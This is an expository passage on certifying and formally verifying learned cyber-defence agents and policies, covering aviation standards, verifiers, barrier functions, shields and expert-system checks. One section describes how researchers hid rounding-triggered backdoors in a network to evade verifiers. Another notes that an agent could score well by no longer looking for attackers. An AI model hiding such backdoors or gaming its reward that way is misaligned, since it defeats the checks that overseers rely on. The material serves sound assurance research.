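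For the vehicle, an evaluator might classify patrols by whether there is combat (2 options), whether the enemy jams communications (2), which computers start out compromised (8), how many false alerts arrive (4 bands) and the type of attacker (5). That makes 640 combinations, or cells. If 1,000 patrols fell into them at random, about 134 cells would stay empty. Each empty cell shows the evaluator a specific combination to test, which neuron coverage does not. Having tested a cell is weaker evidence, because the agent may behave differently in other patrols that fall in the same cell. The evaluator also has to choose the right conditions, and EASA acknowledges that judging completeness takes extensive expert work in most cases.

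### Configuration control

Configuration control establishes exactly which version the engineers tested and whether the same version is in service. It works better for learned systems than any other conventional check, because a model's weights are stored in a file, and a digital fingerprint identifies that file as precisely as it identifies a program. Engineers also need to control the data, the training code, the random seeds, the steps that prepare inputs and the hardware that runs the result. EASA expects developers to trace each data set to its source and to show that every operation on it is reproducible.

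The hardware matters because engineers often train a network on powerful machines and then compress it for a small computer. If the trained policy scores isolation at 0.501 and inaction at 0.499, a rounding difference can reverse the choice. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA wants evidence that such a conversion has not degraded the model's behaviour, as well as an impact analysis whenever the platform changes.

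An agent that learns in service gets a new fingerprint at every update. Regulators have so far excluded such agents. EASA's 2024 guidance rules out online learning, and the FAA will begin with models that stay fixed after deployment.

### How aviation adapts its process

In April 2021, the standards body SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, jointly published *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which reviews whether existing aerospace standards are compatible with machine learning and lists the gaps. Their 2025 slide presentation for the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, summarizes the problem. Conventional engineering starts from requirements, people design the software so that others can audit it, and the code traces to functions. With machine learning, data take over much of the role of requirements, nobody can directly understand the complex design, and its details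 do not trace to functional needs.

EASA's answer is *learning assurance*: planned and systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the result performs as required, including on inputs it has not seen. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, going down from requirements to code and up again through testing. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, extend it to a W. Applied to a network that estimates whether a computer in the vehicle is compromised, the steps are:

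1. Set requirements for the network, such as a maximum rate of missed attacks.
2. Collect, label and prepare the data.
3. Choose the measures of performance, the candidate designs and the training environment.
4. Train the candidates and pick the best.
5. Evaluate that one network on test data it has never met, and study its failures.
6. Convert it to run on the vehicle's computer.
7. Check the converted network for speed, memory use and any loss of accuracy.
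8. Have the use of the data verified independently, from collection to testing.
9. Verify the requirements of the complete system.

The middle of the W is the trained network at step 5. The network has passed its tests by then but changes form before anyone uses it, and ordinary software has no equivalent stage.

Data sets are checked much as requirements are in conventional development, because a labelled example works as a small requirement: given these alerts, the right answer is "compromised". EASA asks developers to specify the accuracy, origin, labelling, completeness and representativeness of their data before they verify it. For safety-related uses, the test set must share no data point with the sets used in training. That rule would be too weak for the vehicle, because two alerts a second apart in the same attack are different data points with nearly the same content. All the alerts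 from an attack should therefore go either to the test set or to the sets used in training.

EASA also wants a numerical limit on how much worse the network may perform in service than in training. One classical limit on this gap, which holds with probability $1-\delta$ over the choice of training data, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d \,\log(2N/d) + \log(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples. The number $d$, the *VC dimension*, is the size of the largest set of examples that networks of this design could label in every possible way. With $d = 10{,}000$, a million examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 0.23. A network with 4% errors in training might then make 27% in service. Bringing the limit down to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for large networks and points to limits derived from testing. By a standard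 inequality, 10,000 independent test examples bring the corresponding margin to about 0.012, whatever the size of the network. This is the main reason to guard the test set so carefully.

All of this fits the network that estimates compromise better than the policy that acts on the estimate. Developers train the estimator on labelled examples (*supervised learning*). A policy trained by trial and error (*reinforcement learning*) has no labelled data set, and its own actions determine what it sees next. The nearest equivalent to data requirements for the policy would be requirements on the simulator, the reward and the mix of scenarios, with some scenarios held back for testing.

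### Where the rules stand

EASA is turning its guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it presents as aviation's response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. Another proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules consultation on it for 2026 and final decisions for 2027.

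The regulatory work builds on the 2024 concept paper, which leaves out reinforcement learning. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a new issue of the paper that adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which a person may not be present. An agent that defends a vehicle without asking the crew would count as advanced automation.

The joint industry standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, would supply the detailed method. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which describes a hardware design for running neural networks, predicts that regulators will recognise it as a means of compliance. SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to finish the standard in June 2026 after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

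Publishing the draft would not help the vehicle's designers much, because its first issue covers only supervised learning, with no learning in service, and only up to level C. It also leaves out information security, which is the whole job of a cyber-defence agent. EUROCAE plans to analyse the gaps for reinforcement learning by 30 June 2027. At level C, the highest level in the draft, DO-178C requires only that tests execute every statement, which happens the first time a network runs.

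### Whether evidence about the process is enough

SAE International and EUROCAE defend an approach based on the development process. Their draft sets stricter objectives where failure would matter more, and it excludes the most critical functions and the least familiar kinds of learning. It also includes tests of the trained model, so the dispute is about emphasis. They have a good argument, because a test score is only as reliable as the data behind it. If developers mislabelled attacks or let test cases leak into the training data, the score will look excellent, and only a check of the process will show why.

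The FAA objects that the draft stresses the process over the product that people will use. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency wants requirements and evidence for the deployed model itself, covering its precision, its behaviour inside and outside the operating domain, its expected error, the confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to small input changes, and the completeness of its data.

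The FAA has tried its case-by-case approach on a function from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. A compact neural network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, and the FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules. This case was easy because the function is level D, the pilot makes the decision, and engineers can presumably compare the network with the algorithm it replaces. They could not make that comparison for an agent that defends a vehicle under attack, because nobody has a conventional algorithm for that task.

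The FAA's argument is stronger for learned policies. A sound process constrains ordinary code quite tightly because it produces a design and source code that a reviewer can compare with the requirements, but it constrains a policy much less. The three retrainings of KEEP differed only in their seeds, yet their scores varied widely, and the process evidence would have been almost the same for all of them. EASA's own guidance makes a similar allowance in one place, where it requires developers to qualify their training software only to the extent that they rely on it as evidence.

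An evaluator of agent B should therefore use the process records to decide whether to believe the test results, and use the results to judge the agent. Some properties on the FAA's list, most clearly sensitivity, are hard to establish by testing. Suppose the policy reads 40 detector scores, each of which could be slightly too high or too low. A single observation then has $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, possible combinations of errors, and a million tests would cover fewer than one in a million of them.

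## Proving properties of a learned policy mathematically

A mathematical proof can cover every one of those trillion combinations of detector errors, and all smaller errors as well, because it works with whole ranges of inputs at once. For a network that computes a function $f$, the proof establishes that

$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X,$$

where $X$ is a set of inputs and $Y$ is the set of acceptable outputs. For the vehicle, $X$ might contain every observation in which each detector score lies within 0.05 of a recorded value, and $Y$ every output that ranks "do nothing" above "isolate the radio". (If the policy draws its actions at random, $Y$ can instead cap the probability of isolating.) Researchers call the search for such a proof *neural network verification*, and the program that carries it out a *verifier*. The search ends with a proof, with a counterexample, or with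 no answer in the time allowed.

### A proof by hand

Take a tiny network whose input $x$ is the alert level on the radio computer, from 0 to 2. It has two hidden neurons of the most common kind, *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x-1), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2.$$

The agent isolates the radio if $y$ exceeds 1.5. We want to prove that it never does so for any $x$ between 0 and 2.

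The method that needs the least computation carries an interval through each step. Since $x$ lies in $[0, 2]$, so does $h_1$. Since $x - 1$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, $h_2$ lies in $[0, 1]$. The smallest difference is then $0 - 1 = -1$ and the largest is $2 - 0 = 2$, which gives $y \in [-1, 2]$. The attempted proof fails because that range includes values above 1.5, but this does not show that the policy has a fault. The true range of $y$ is only $[0, 1]$. The upper bound is loose because it combines $h_1 = 2$, which requires $x = 2$, with $h_2 = 0$, which requires $x \le 1$.

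Splitting the problem where the second neuron switches on removes this slack:

- If $x$ is between 0 and 1, then $h_2 = 0$, so $y = h_1$ lies in $[0, 1]$.
- If $x$ is between 1 and 2, both neurons are on. Intervals alone would still give $y \in [0, 2]$, but we can now drop both maxima and write $y = x - (x - 1) = 1$.

In both cases $y$ is at most 1, which completes the proof for every real number in the range.

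The best current verifiers work much the same way. They compute bounds that are quick to compute, keep formulas where plain intervals would lose too much precision, and split a case in two when the bounds are too loose. The first neuron above never needed a split because its input is never negative. In the worst case, though, $n$ neurons need $2^n$ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

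### From days to seconds on a collision-avoidance system

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on a prototype of ACAS Xu, which tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system's designers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about fitting it on certified aircraft hardware. They were exploring a replacement made of 45 small neural networks that take up less than 3 MB in total. Each network takes five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulation could not rule out bad advice in situations that were not simulated.

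Each network has 300 ReLUs, each either active or inactive, which gives $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, combinations. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by searching for a counterexample with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints. It temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to violate the ReLU function, then repairs the violation. Only after five repairs to the same ReLU does it split, considering the active and inactive cases separately. Often, only about 10% of the ReLUs had to be split.

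Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, with varied results. Reluplex proved that, under the conditions specified in two of the properties, the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. The proofs covered all 42 networks concerned and took about 8 hours in total for one property and 3.5 hours for the other. Checking another property took more than four days across 41 networks and timed out on four more. Reluplex also took 11 hours to find an input on which one network contradicted the original table, a fault the developers planned to fix by retraining.

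Thirty-five networks violated one property, which required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The engineers then decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks favour repeating their previous advice. The verifier had worked correctly and exposed an error in the specification, so this was a finding about validation.

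Verifiers now settle the same questions much faster. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a contest between 13 verifiers. Three of them settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, usually took less than three seconds per query. One property that Reluplex had failed to settle, about strong turns when the aircraft are far apart vertically, is false, and each of the three found a counterexample in under two seconds. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since most entrants ran on graphics processors.

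The following results are for α,β-CROWN on five of the competition's sets of queries.

| Networks | Weights | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
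| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The time limit ranged from 20 seconds per query for the sentence classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for VGG16. The size of the input set $X$ can matter as much as the size of the network. VGG16 is the largest network in the table and has no unsettled queries, but some of its queries let only one pixel of the image change, while those for CIFAR-100 let every pixel change a little. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100 queries, had also removed the ones that a quick method could prove.

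Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this lowers its accuracy. On a simpler image task, networks trained this way were about 84% accurate when the training guarded against pixel changes of up to 2/255, and about 57% accurate when it guarded against changes of up to 8/255.

Verifiers are software and have bugs. Eight of the 13 entries gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A false proof is the more dangerous error, and the organisers catch it only if another verifier finds a counterexample or they know the answer in advance. On one set of 200 image queries, one verifier reported proofs for all 200, while the next best reported 123. That might be a real advance, but whoever built the set had removed cases with easily found counterexamples, so it was unlikely to expose a faulty verifier. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually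 to output proofs that a separate program can check. This matters more as AI writes the verifiers. Two people using Claude Code built the second-placed entry, Vibecheck, over two months, and it had no wrong answers.

Agent B's policy, with 50,000 weights and 40 detector scores, is well within the sizes in the table. An evaluator could take 1,000 recorded observations and check, for each, whether errors of up to 0.05 in all the scores could change the action. At four seconds per query, this would take just over an hour and would answer the question about sensitivity that testing could not. It would not show whether the action was right, so a policy that consistently isolates the wrong computer could still pass.

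### From one decision to a whole patrol

A crew cares about what happens over a patrol, and that depends on how the network, the vehicle and the attacker respond to each action. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes checking a neural network by itself from checking it as a controller, where the specification concerns the states of the system it controls, which control engineers call the *plant*. The second kind of proof needs a model of the plant.

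*Reachability analysis* starts with a set of possible states and computes the actions the policy could take in them. It then uses the model to compute a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats. If none of the sets includes an unsafe state, the policy is safe for that number of steps. But each set has to be somewhat too large, for the same reason as the hand-worked interval, and the excess compounds. If each step made the set 10% too wide and nothing corrected the error, the set would be about 117 times too wide after 50 steps.

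The excess can also come from the plant, the system that the network controls. *Closing the Loop* (2026) presents a verifier that can either split a neuron or tighten its bounds on the system as a whole, depending on which is likely to help more. On its main set of benchmarks, the verifier never split a neuron, because most of the error came from the plant. In one case, only 7 of the network's 500 neurons could be either on or off.

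A *barrier function* avoids the accumulation because it needs a check of only one step. It is a function $B$ of the state with three properties:

- $B \le 0$ in every starting state.
- $B > 0$ in every unsafe state.
- If $B \le 0$ now, then $B \le 0$ after the policy's next action, whatever the model allows to happen.

A system that starts at or below zero can then never cross into an unsafe state, however long it runs.

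Consider a robot that approaches a wall $d$ metres away at $v$ metres per step. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1, and it then moves by the new speed. Braking from speed $v$ takes $(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1 = v(v-1)/2$ metres, so we can use

$$B(d, v) = \frac{v(v-1)}{2} - d.$$

At $v = 4$ and $d = 9$, $B = -3$ and the robot can still stop. If the policy keeps its speed, the robot moves to $d = 5$ and $B$ rises to 1, so it can no longer avoid a crash. If it brakes, it reaches $d = 6$ at speed 3 and $B$ stays at −3. A verifier has to show that the policy makes an acceptable choice at every distance and speed where $B \le 0$.

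For harder problems, developers often train a second network to serve as the barrier and then try to prove that it works. The 2026 competition included 12 such queries, for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three verifiers settled all of them, with six proofs and six counterexamples, so a trained barrier can't be relied on until it has been verified.

### A shield on a small grid

Engineers can also block forbidden actions with a *shield*, a small verified component placed after the policy, without proving anything about the policy itself. The shield must look far enough ahead to block actions that would make a later failure unavoidable.

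Suppose a robot crosses the grid below from left to right. It moves one column at every step and can also go up or down one row.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | safe | trap | trap | obstacle |
| Middle row | safe | safe | obstacle | obstacle |
| Bottom row | safe | safe | safe | goal |

Building the shield starts with the nine cells that have no obstacle. Each pass removes any cell, other than the goal, from which every move leads to an obstacle or to a cell already removed. The first pass removes the top cell in column 3, because both of its moves end in an obstacle. The second removes the top cell in column 2, whose only moves lead to the cell just removed or to an obstacle. The third removes nothing, so seven cells remain. Each one except the goal has a move to another remaining cell.

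During operation the shield blocks any move out of these seven cells. In the top left corner, for example, it forces the robot to move down. A filter that checked only one step ahead would let the robot continue along the top row, since the next cell is empty, but by column 3 no action could keep it safe.

Engineers need to verify only this short calculation and the code that applies it. The guarantee holds for any policy they attach, including one that has been retrained or is still learning, which none of the proofs about networks provide. It does not ensure that the policy performs well, and a policy that depends heavily on its shield may perform badly, so evaluators should count how often the shield intervenes.

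On the vehicle, the filter that stops the agent from cutting the radio in combat is a shield with no lookahead. It would need lookahead if restoring the radio took five minutes and the agent couldn't interrupt the process. The shield would then have to block any restoration that might still be running when combat began. If combat could begin at any moment, it would block every restoration and leave the attacker in control of the radio. Someone has to decide whether that is better than risking having the radio down for a restoration when combat begins.

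The robot's shield always has the robot's location, but the vehicle's shield can't determine which computers are compromised, so it can't enforce any rule that depends on that.

### When the property or the model is wrong

Requirements for ACAS Xu are easy to state because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Nobody has a formula for the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, so most proofs about images cover only small pixel changes to particular pictures, which leaves out most of what could go wrong on a road.

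Researchers have a partial solution for image inputs. In one competition benchmark for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, a second network generates the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers representing variation in the surroundings. A verifier can then treat the two networks as one and check a property stated in terms of position. The proof applies only to images the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that these resemble real camera images.

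"Suspicious activity" is even harder to define. If an analyst could write down exactly which activity is suspicious, that definition could serve as the detector, and nobody would need to train one. The sentence classifiers in the table illustrate the difficulty. Their developers generated rephrasings of a sentence, turned each into a list of 30 numbers, and sought a proof over the smallest box containing them all. A counterexample may be a point in the box that matches no real sentence, and a proof would not cover rephrasings that fall outside the box.

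An evaluator can still prove useful partial properties. One candidate for the vehicle is *monotonicity*, which means that if the detector's score for a computer rises and nothing else changes, the policy's preference for isolating that computer should not fall. An evaluator can state this property without defining an attack. Checking it requires comparing two runs of the same network, which the competition's new specification language can express. Such properties do fail in practice, and four verifiers in the competition found a counterexample to each of the 50 monotonicity queries about ACAS Xu networks.

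Proofs about behaviour over time also depend on a model that may be wrong. Suppose a move up or down on the grid sometimes fails and the robot goes straight on instead. The shield's guarantee no longer holds, because a robot in the middle of column 2 has to move down to survive. We can repeat the calculation and keep a cell only if some move is safe whether or not it fails. Only the bottom row then remains, so the robot must start there and stay there. A more cautious model gives a more reliable guarantee but leaves the policy less freedom, and sometimes none.

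The same gap exists in more serious work. One set of competition queries concerns the stability of a quadrotor, a small drone with four propellers, and α,β-CROWN settled all 80, 68 of them with proofs. But the queries model the drone's motion with a small neural network trained to approximate the real equations, so the proofs are about that approximation.

For physical machines, engineers can measure the model's error and allow for it. This is much less promising for a computer network under attack, given that Kott and colleagues thought it extremely unlikely that a model of how such a network responds to actions could be sufficiently complete. A proof that the agent will contain any attacker over a whole patrol therefore looks infeasible. But proofs about single decisions need no model of the attacker, and shields that enforce rules about the agent's own actions need little more than a list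 of what each action does and how long it takes.

### When the computer's arithmetic differs from the proof

Most proofs assume that a network computes with exact real numbers, but computers round. In double precision, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ comes out as 0 when the computer works from left to right, because it cannot store $2^{53} + 1$ exactly. If it computes $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ instead, it gets 1. The order in which a computer adds terms can depend on the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs processed at once.

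Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that a verifier's result can hold for the exact network, computed without rounding, but not for the deployed one. Many verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but the bounds they compute are still for the exact network. They prove that interval bounds computed with one order of addition may not contain the result a computer gets with another. If the deployed system always adds in one known order, bounds computed in that order and at the same precision are reliable. If the system may add in any order, finding one that gives reliable bounds is probably very hard.

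To show that this matters in practice, they hid backdoors in a network that recognises handwritten digits. They added neurons that compute sums like the ones above and flip the network's answers when the result indicates a particular precision or order of addition. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. With one backdoor, accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same graphics processor and library when the network processed images in groups of ten instead of one at a time.

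Szász and colleagues then ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers on the first 100 test images. All ten caught the easiest backdoor, but six missed one of medium difficulty, and all ten missed both the hardest one and the one triggered by a change of precision. The hardest backdoor did not activate in the eight environments they tried, so it is weaker evidence of practical danger. The precision backdoor worked as designed.

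These are sabotaged networks, and it is fair to ask whether rounding ever matters in an honest one. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this with a fast method of proving that small input changes cannot alter a classification. The method compares the *margin*, which is the winning class's lead over another class, with a bound $L$ on how quickly that lead can change. If

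$$\text{margin} > L\,\varepsilon$$

for every other class, no change of size up to $\varepsilon$ can alter the answer. With a margin of 2, $L = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the lead can shrink by at most 1.5, so the answer stands.

Murray looked for errors in a program that applies this test in exact arithmetic and has a formal proof of correctness. On three normally trained image networks, he found false guarantees only for changes between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$, which are far too small to matter. He found none at the usual sizes, between 0.141 and 0.3.

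Murray then changed the weights of the digit network. He added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel and the guarantees stay the same, but on a computer the rounding errors grow about a millionfold. The network's accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%. The program still guaranteed 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. On a network for colour photographs, the same change produced false guarantees for at least 7.9% of the certified images.

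He fixes this by requiring the margin to exceed $L\varepsilon$ plus a bound on how far rounding could move the outputs for any input in the permitted range. The resulting program rejects every guarantee he had refuted and takes milliseconds per image. It loses few valid guarantees except on the photographs, where extra measurements before deployment recover most of those lost. The method covers simple layered networks computed with standard rounding rules. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the program that applies it.

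The right precaution for the vehicle depends on where the weights came from. If the designers trained the policy themselves, rounding will probably matter only when two actions are almost tied, and the evaluator can ask for proofs that one beats the other by a clear margin. Weights from an outside supplier could hide a backdoor that such proofs would miss. The evaluator would then need a proof that accounts for rounding on the vehicle's own computer, with the precision and order of operations fixed before the proof and unchanged in service.

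## Whether learned knowledge can be validated

A proof can show that small detector errors never change agent B's decision, but it cannot show that the decision is based on correct information about malware, detectors and the vehicle. The NATO group asked whether verification and validation apply to this kind of knowledge at all. Engineers had a partial answer in the 1980s, when people still wrote down an agent's knowledge as rules.

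### Checking knowledge written as rules

An *expert system* stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, and a separate program, the *inference engine*, applies them. In *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance*, Batarseh, Freeman and Huang (2021) found that research on checking AI concentrated on such systems until the early 1990s. Work on data-driven methods surged only after 2000.

Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, wrote a program to check the rules of ONCOCIN, which advised doctors on cancer treatment. The program lists every combination of the conditions that a group of rules mentions, then looks up which rules apply to each combination. Here is the same procedure on four invented rules for the vehicle's radio computer:

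1. If there is an alert and the file check fails, isolate the computer.
2. If there is an alert, isolate the computer.
3. If the vehicle is in combat, leave the computer connected.
4. If there is no alert and the file check passes, leave the computer connected.

| Alert | File check | In combat | Rules that apply | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | fails | no | 1, 2 | redundancy |
| yes | passes | no | 2 | |
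| yes | fails | yes | 1, 2, 3 | contradiction |
| yes | passes | yes | 2, 3 | contradiction |
| no | fails | no | none | missing case |
| no | fails | yes | 3 | |
| no | passes | no | 4 | |
| no | passes | yes | 3, 4 | redundancy |

Suwa and colleagues regard only contradictions as definite errors. Redundant rules may do no harm until someone edits one and forgets the other, but in a system that adds up evidence, they cause the same evidence to be counted twice. When the program checked seven ONCOCIN rules for the dose of one drug, it found a contradictory pair, a redundant pair and two combinations with no rule.

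*Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) treats all such findings as symptoms that a person has to diagnose. In the example, whoever wrote rule 1 may have meant "if there is *no* alert and the file check fails". That mistake would explain both the redundancy in the top row and the missing case.

Rules can also form a loop, for example "if a computer is compromised, isolate it" and "if a computer is isolated, treat it as compromised". A simple inference engine could follow this loop forever. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* describes a program that looks for such loops. Preece and colleagues point out that many loops are harmless because the engine detects them and stops, but the rules are useful only if a fact from outside the loop can trigger one of them.

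Comparing rules two at a time can miss contradictions. *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (Rushby, 1988), a report for NASA, gives an example with five rules. No two of them conflict, but one fact leads through some of the rules to a conclusion and through others to its opposite. Finding such a contradiction requires following whole chains of rules.

Correcting rule 1 as above and adding "and the vehicle is not in combat" to rules 1 and 2 repairs the example. Every combination then has an answer, and no two answers conflict. Swapping "isolate" and "leave connected" in all four rules leaves the table just as complete and free of contradictions, but the agent now cuts the radio throughout every battle and ignores every alert outside battle. Checking the rules against each other cannot catch this error, because nothing in the check refers to radios or malware.

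Checking whether rules are true requires a source of truth outside the rules. Rushby recounts a comparison of two systems for diagnosing faults in a satellite's power supply. Developers wrote one system's 110 rules by hand. A checking program found seven problems in them, and the system correctly diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated failures. The other system's 75 rules were generated automatically from a model of how the power supply works. The checker found no problems in them, and the system correctly diagnosed all 14 failures. Fourteen cases is a small sample, but the approach makes sense because comparing a model of a circuit with the circuit itself is easier than judging 110 separate rules. It works only where people understand the underlying mechanism well, which excludes most of medicine and most of what an attacker might do.

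### The blinded evaluation of MYCIN

MYCIN was an expert system that recommended drugs for serious infections. Its developers had compared it with specialists once before, but the specialists knew which advice came from the program and disagreed about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a better test.

A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult past cases of meningitis, including at least one each of the bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous forms. MYCIN, five specialists at Stanford, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received served as a tenth prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a uniform format, without knowing that a computer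 had written some of them. A prescription counted as acceptable if the rater considered it equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most raters (of 10) | Cases with a treatable infection left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
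| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's score of 65% is best judged against the other rows, because the raters disagreed so often that no prescriber could have scored close to 100%. In one case, four raters would have given penicillin, as MYCIN did, and the other four rejected it because they also wanted a second drug. MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was only two ratings out of 80, so the study supports the claim that MYCIN was about as good as a specialist, but not that it was better.

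Although MYCIN's rules were readable, the most persuasive evidence about them came from the advice they produced, which raters assessed without ever seeing the rules.

Rushby objects that ten cases can show that a system can work well, but not how often it works badly. Yu and colleagues did report other tests on several hundred cases. As a warning, Rushby cites R1, a program that chose and arranged the components of computers for customers. Its developers accepted it after experts had reviewed the 50 most recent orders, many of them trivial. A year later, a person was still checking R1's output and changing 40% to 50% of it.

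Experts are also a fallible standard. In a study of university students that Rushby cites, experts' predictions of grades correlated 0.37 with the actual grades, while an equally weighted sum of the same information correlated 0.60. He suggests using such simple formulas to screen large numbers of tests, so that experts need to look mainly at cases where the formula and the system disagree.

### Requirements on service and on competence

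Rushby's most useful proposal for learned agents is to split their requirements into two kinds. *Service requirements* cover things like input formats, speed and the explanations a system must provide, and engineers can specify and test them as they would for any other software. *Competency requirements* cover knowledge or skill, and he divides them into the competence people want, which they may only be able to describe by comparison with an expert, and the minimum they will tolerate.

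The minimum is often much easier to write down. One of his examples is a program that planned how to load army equipment onto aircraft, including equipment that crews would drop by parachute. Nobody could say whether a given plan was the best. But the aircraft had to stay balanced at every stage of unloading, and a second program could check this by calculating the centre of gravity.

For the vehicle, answering an alert within two seconds is a service requirement. Never cutting the radio in combat is a minimum competency requirement. The desired competency requirement is to recognise compromised computers as well as an experienced defender does. The shield from the previous section can enforce the minimum requirement without any knowledge of malware. The NATO group's question is therefore hard only for the desired competency, which is also the part developers leave to learning.

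### What can be inspected in AICA's three sketches of learning

Kott and colleagues sketch three ways in which AICA might learn, and each stores knowledge in a different form.

The simplest is a collection of past episodes. Suppose the agent has just taken actions 13 and 76 and wants to reach a situation with a value of at least 0.75. It finds an old episode in which it took actions 13, 76, 6 and 52 and ended at 0.83, so it now takes actions 6 and 52. An evaluator can read every episode and compare it with the logs. The evaluator can also adapt the checks for rules by looking for episodes with the same actions but very different values, and for situations that no episode resembles. But the evaluator cannot tell from reading an old episode whether it fits the new situation. The agent in this example matches episodes only by their actions, so it would treat a quiet network and a network under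 attack alike.

The values assigned to episodes need checking too. Kott and colleagues offer a deliberately crude way to set them. Experts rate how strongly each observation suggests an attack, and a higher total lowers the episode's value. An agent that stopped looking for attackers would therefore score well, because it would make fewer observations that suggest an attack.

In the second sketch, a neural network takes in recent actions and observations and outputs a value for each possible next action. In the worked example, the three values are 0.07, 0.023 and 0.79, so the agent takes the third action. The weights are unreadable, but the outputs are predictions that an evaluator can compare with what happens next in a simulator. In normal operation, this comparison tests only the value of the action the agent chose. If the network wrongly gives restoring the radio a value of 0.023, the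 agent will never restore it and the error will never show. To detect such errors, the evaluator has to force the agent to take some of the actions it rejected.

In the third sketch, the agent learns the reward from examples set by a human expert or another agent. The evaluator can use the learned reward to rank pairs of situations and ask officers whether the rankings are correct. This check matters because many different rewards fit the same examples. If the teacher never touches the radio in combat, the agent might learn that the radio is valuable in combat, or that doing anything in combat is bad. Both rewards fit everything the teacher did, but if malware takes over the navigation computer during a battle, only the second penalizes the agent for responding.

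### Extracting a decision tree from a policy

If nobody can read a network, a simpler model might stand in for it. One such model is a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method of training a decision tree to copy a network.

Training the tree only on situations that the network encounters works badly, because the tree's first mistake can take it somewhere the network never went. VIPER therefore runs the current tree, records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached, adds these examples to the data and trains a new tree. It repeats this many times and keeps the best tree. It also gives more weight to situations where a mistake would be costly. The weight of a situation $s$ is

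$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a),$$

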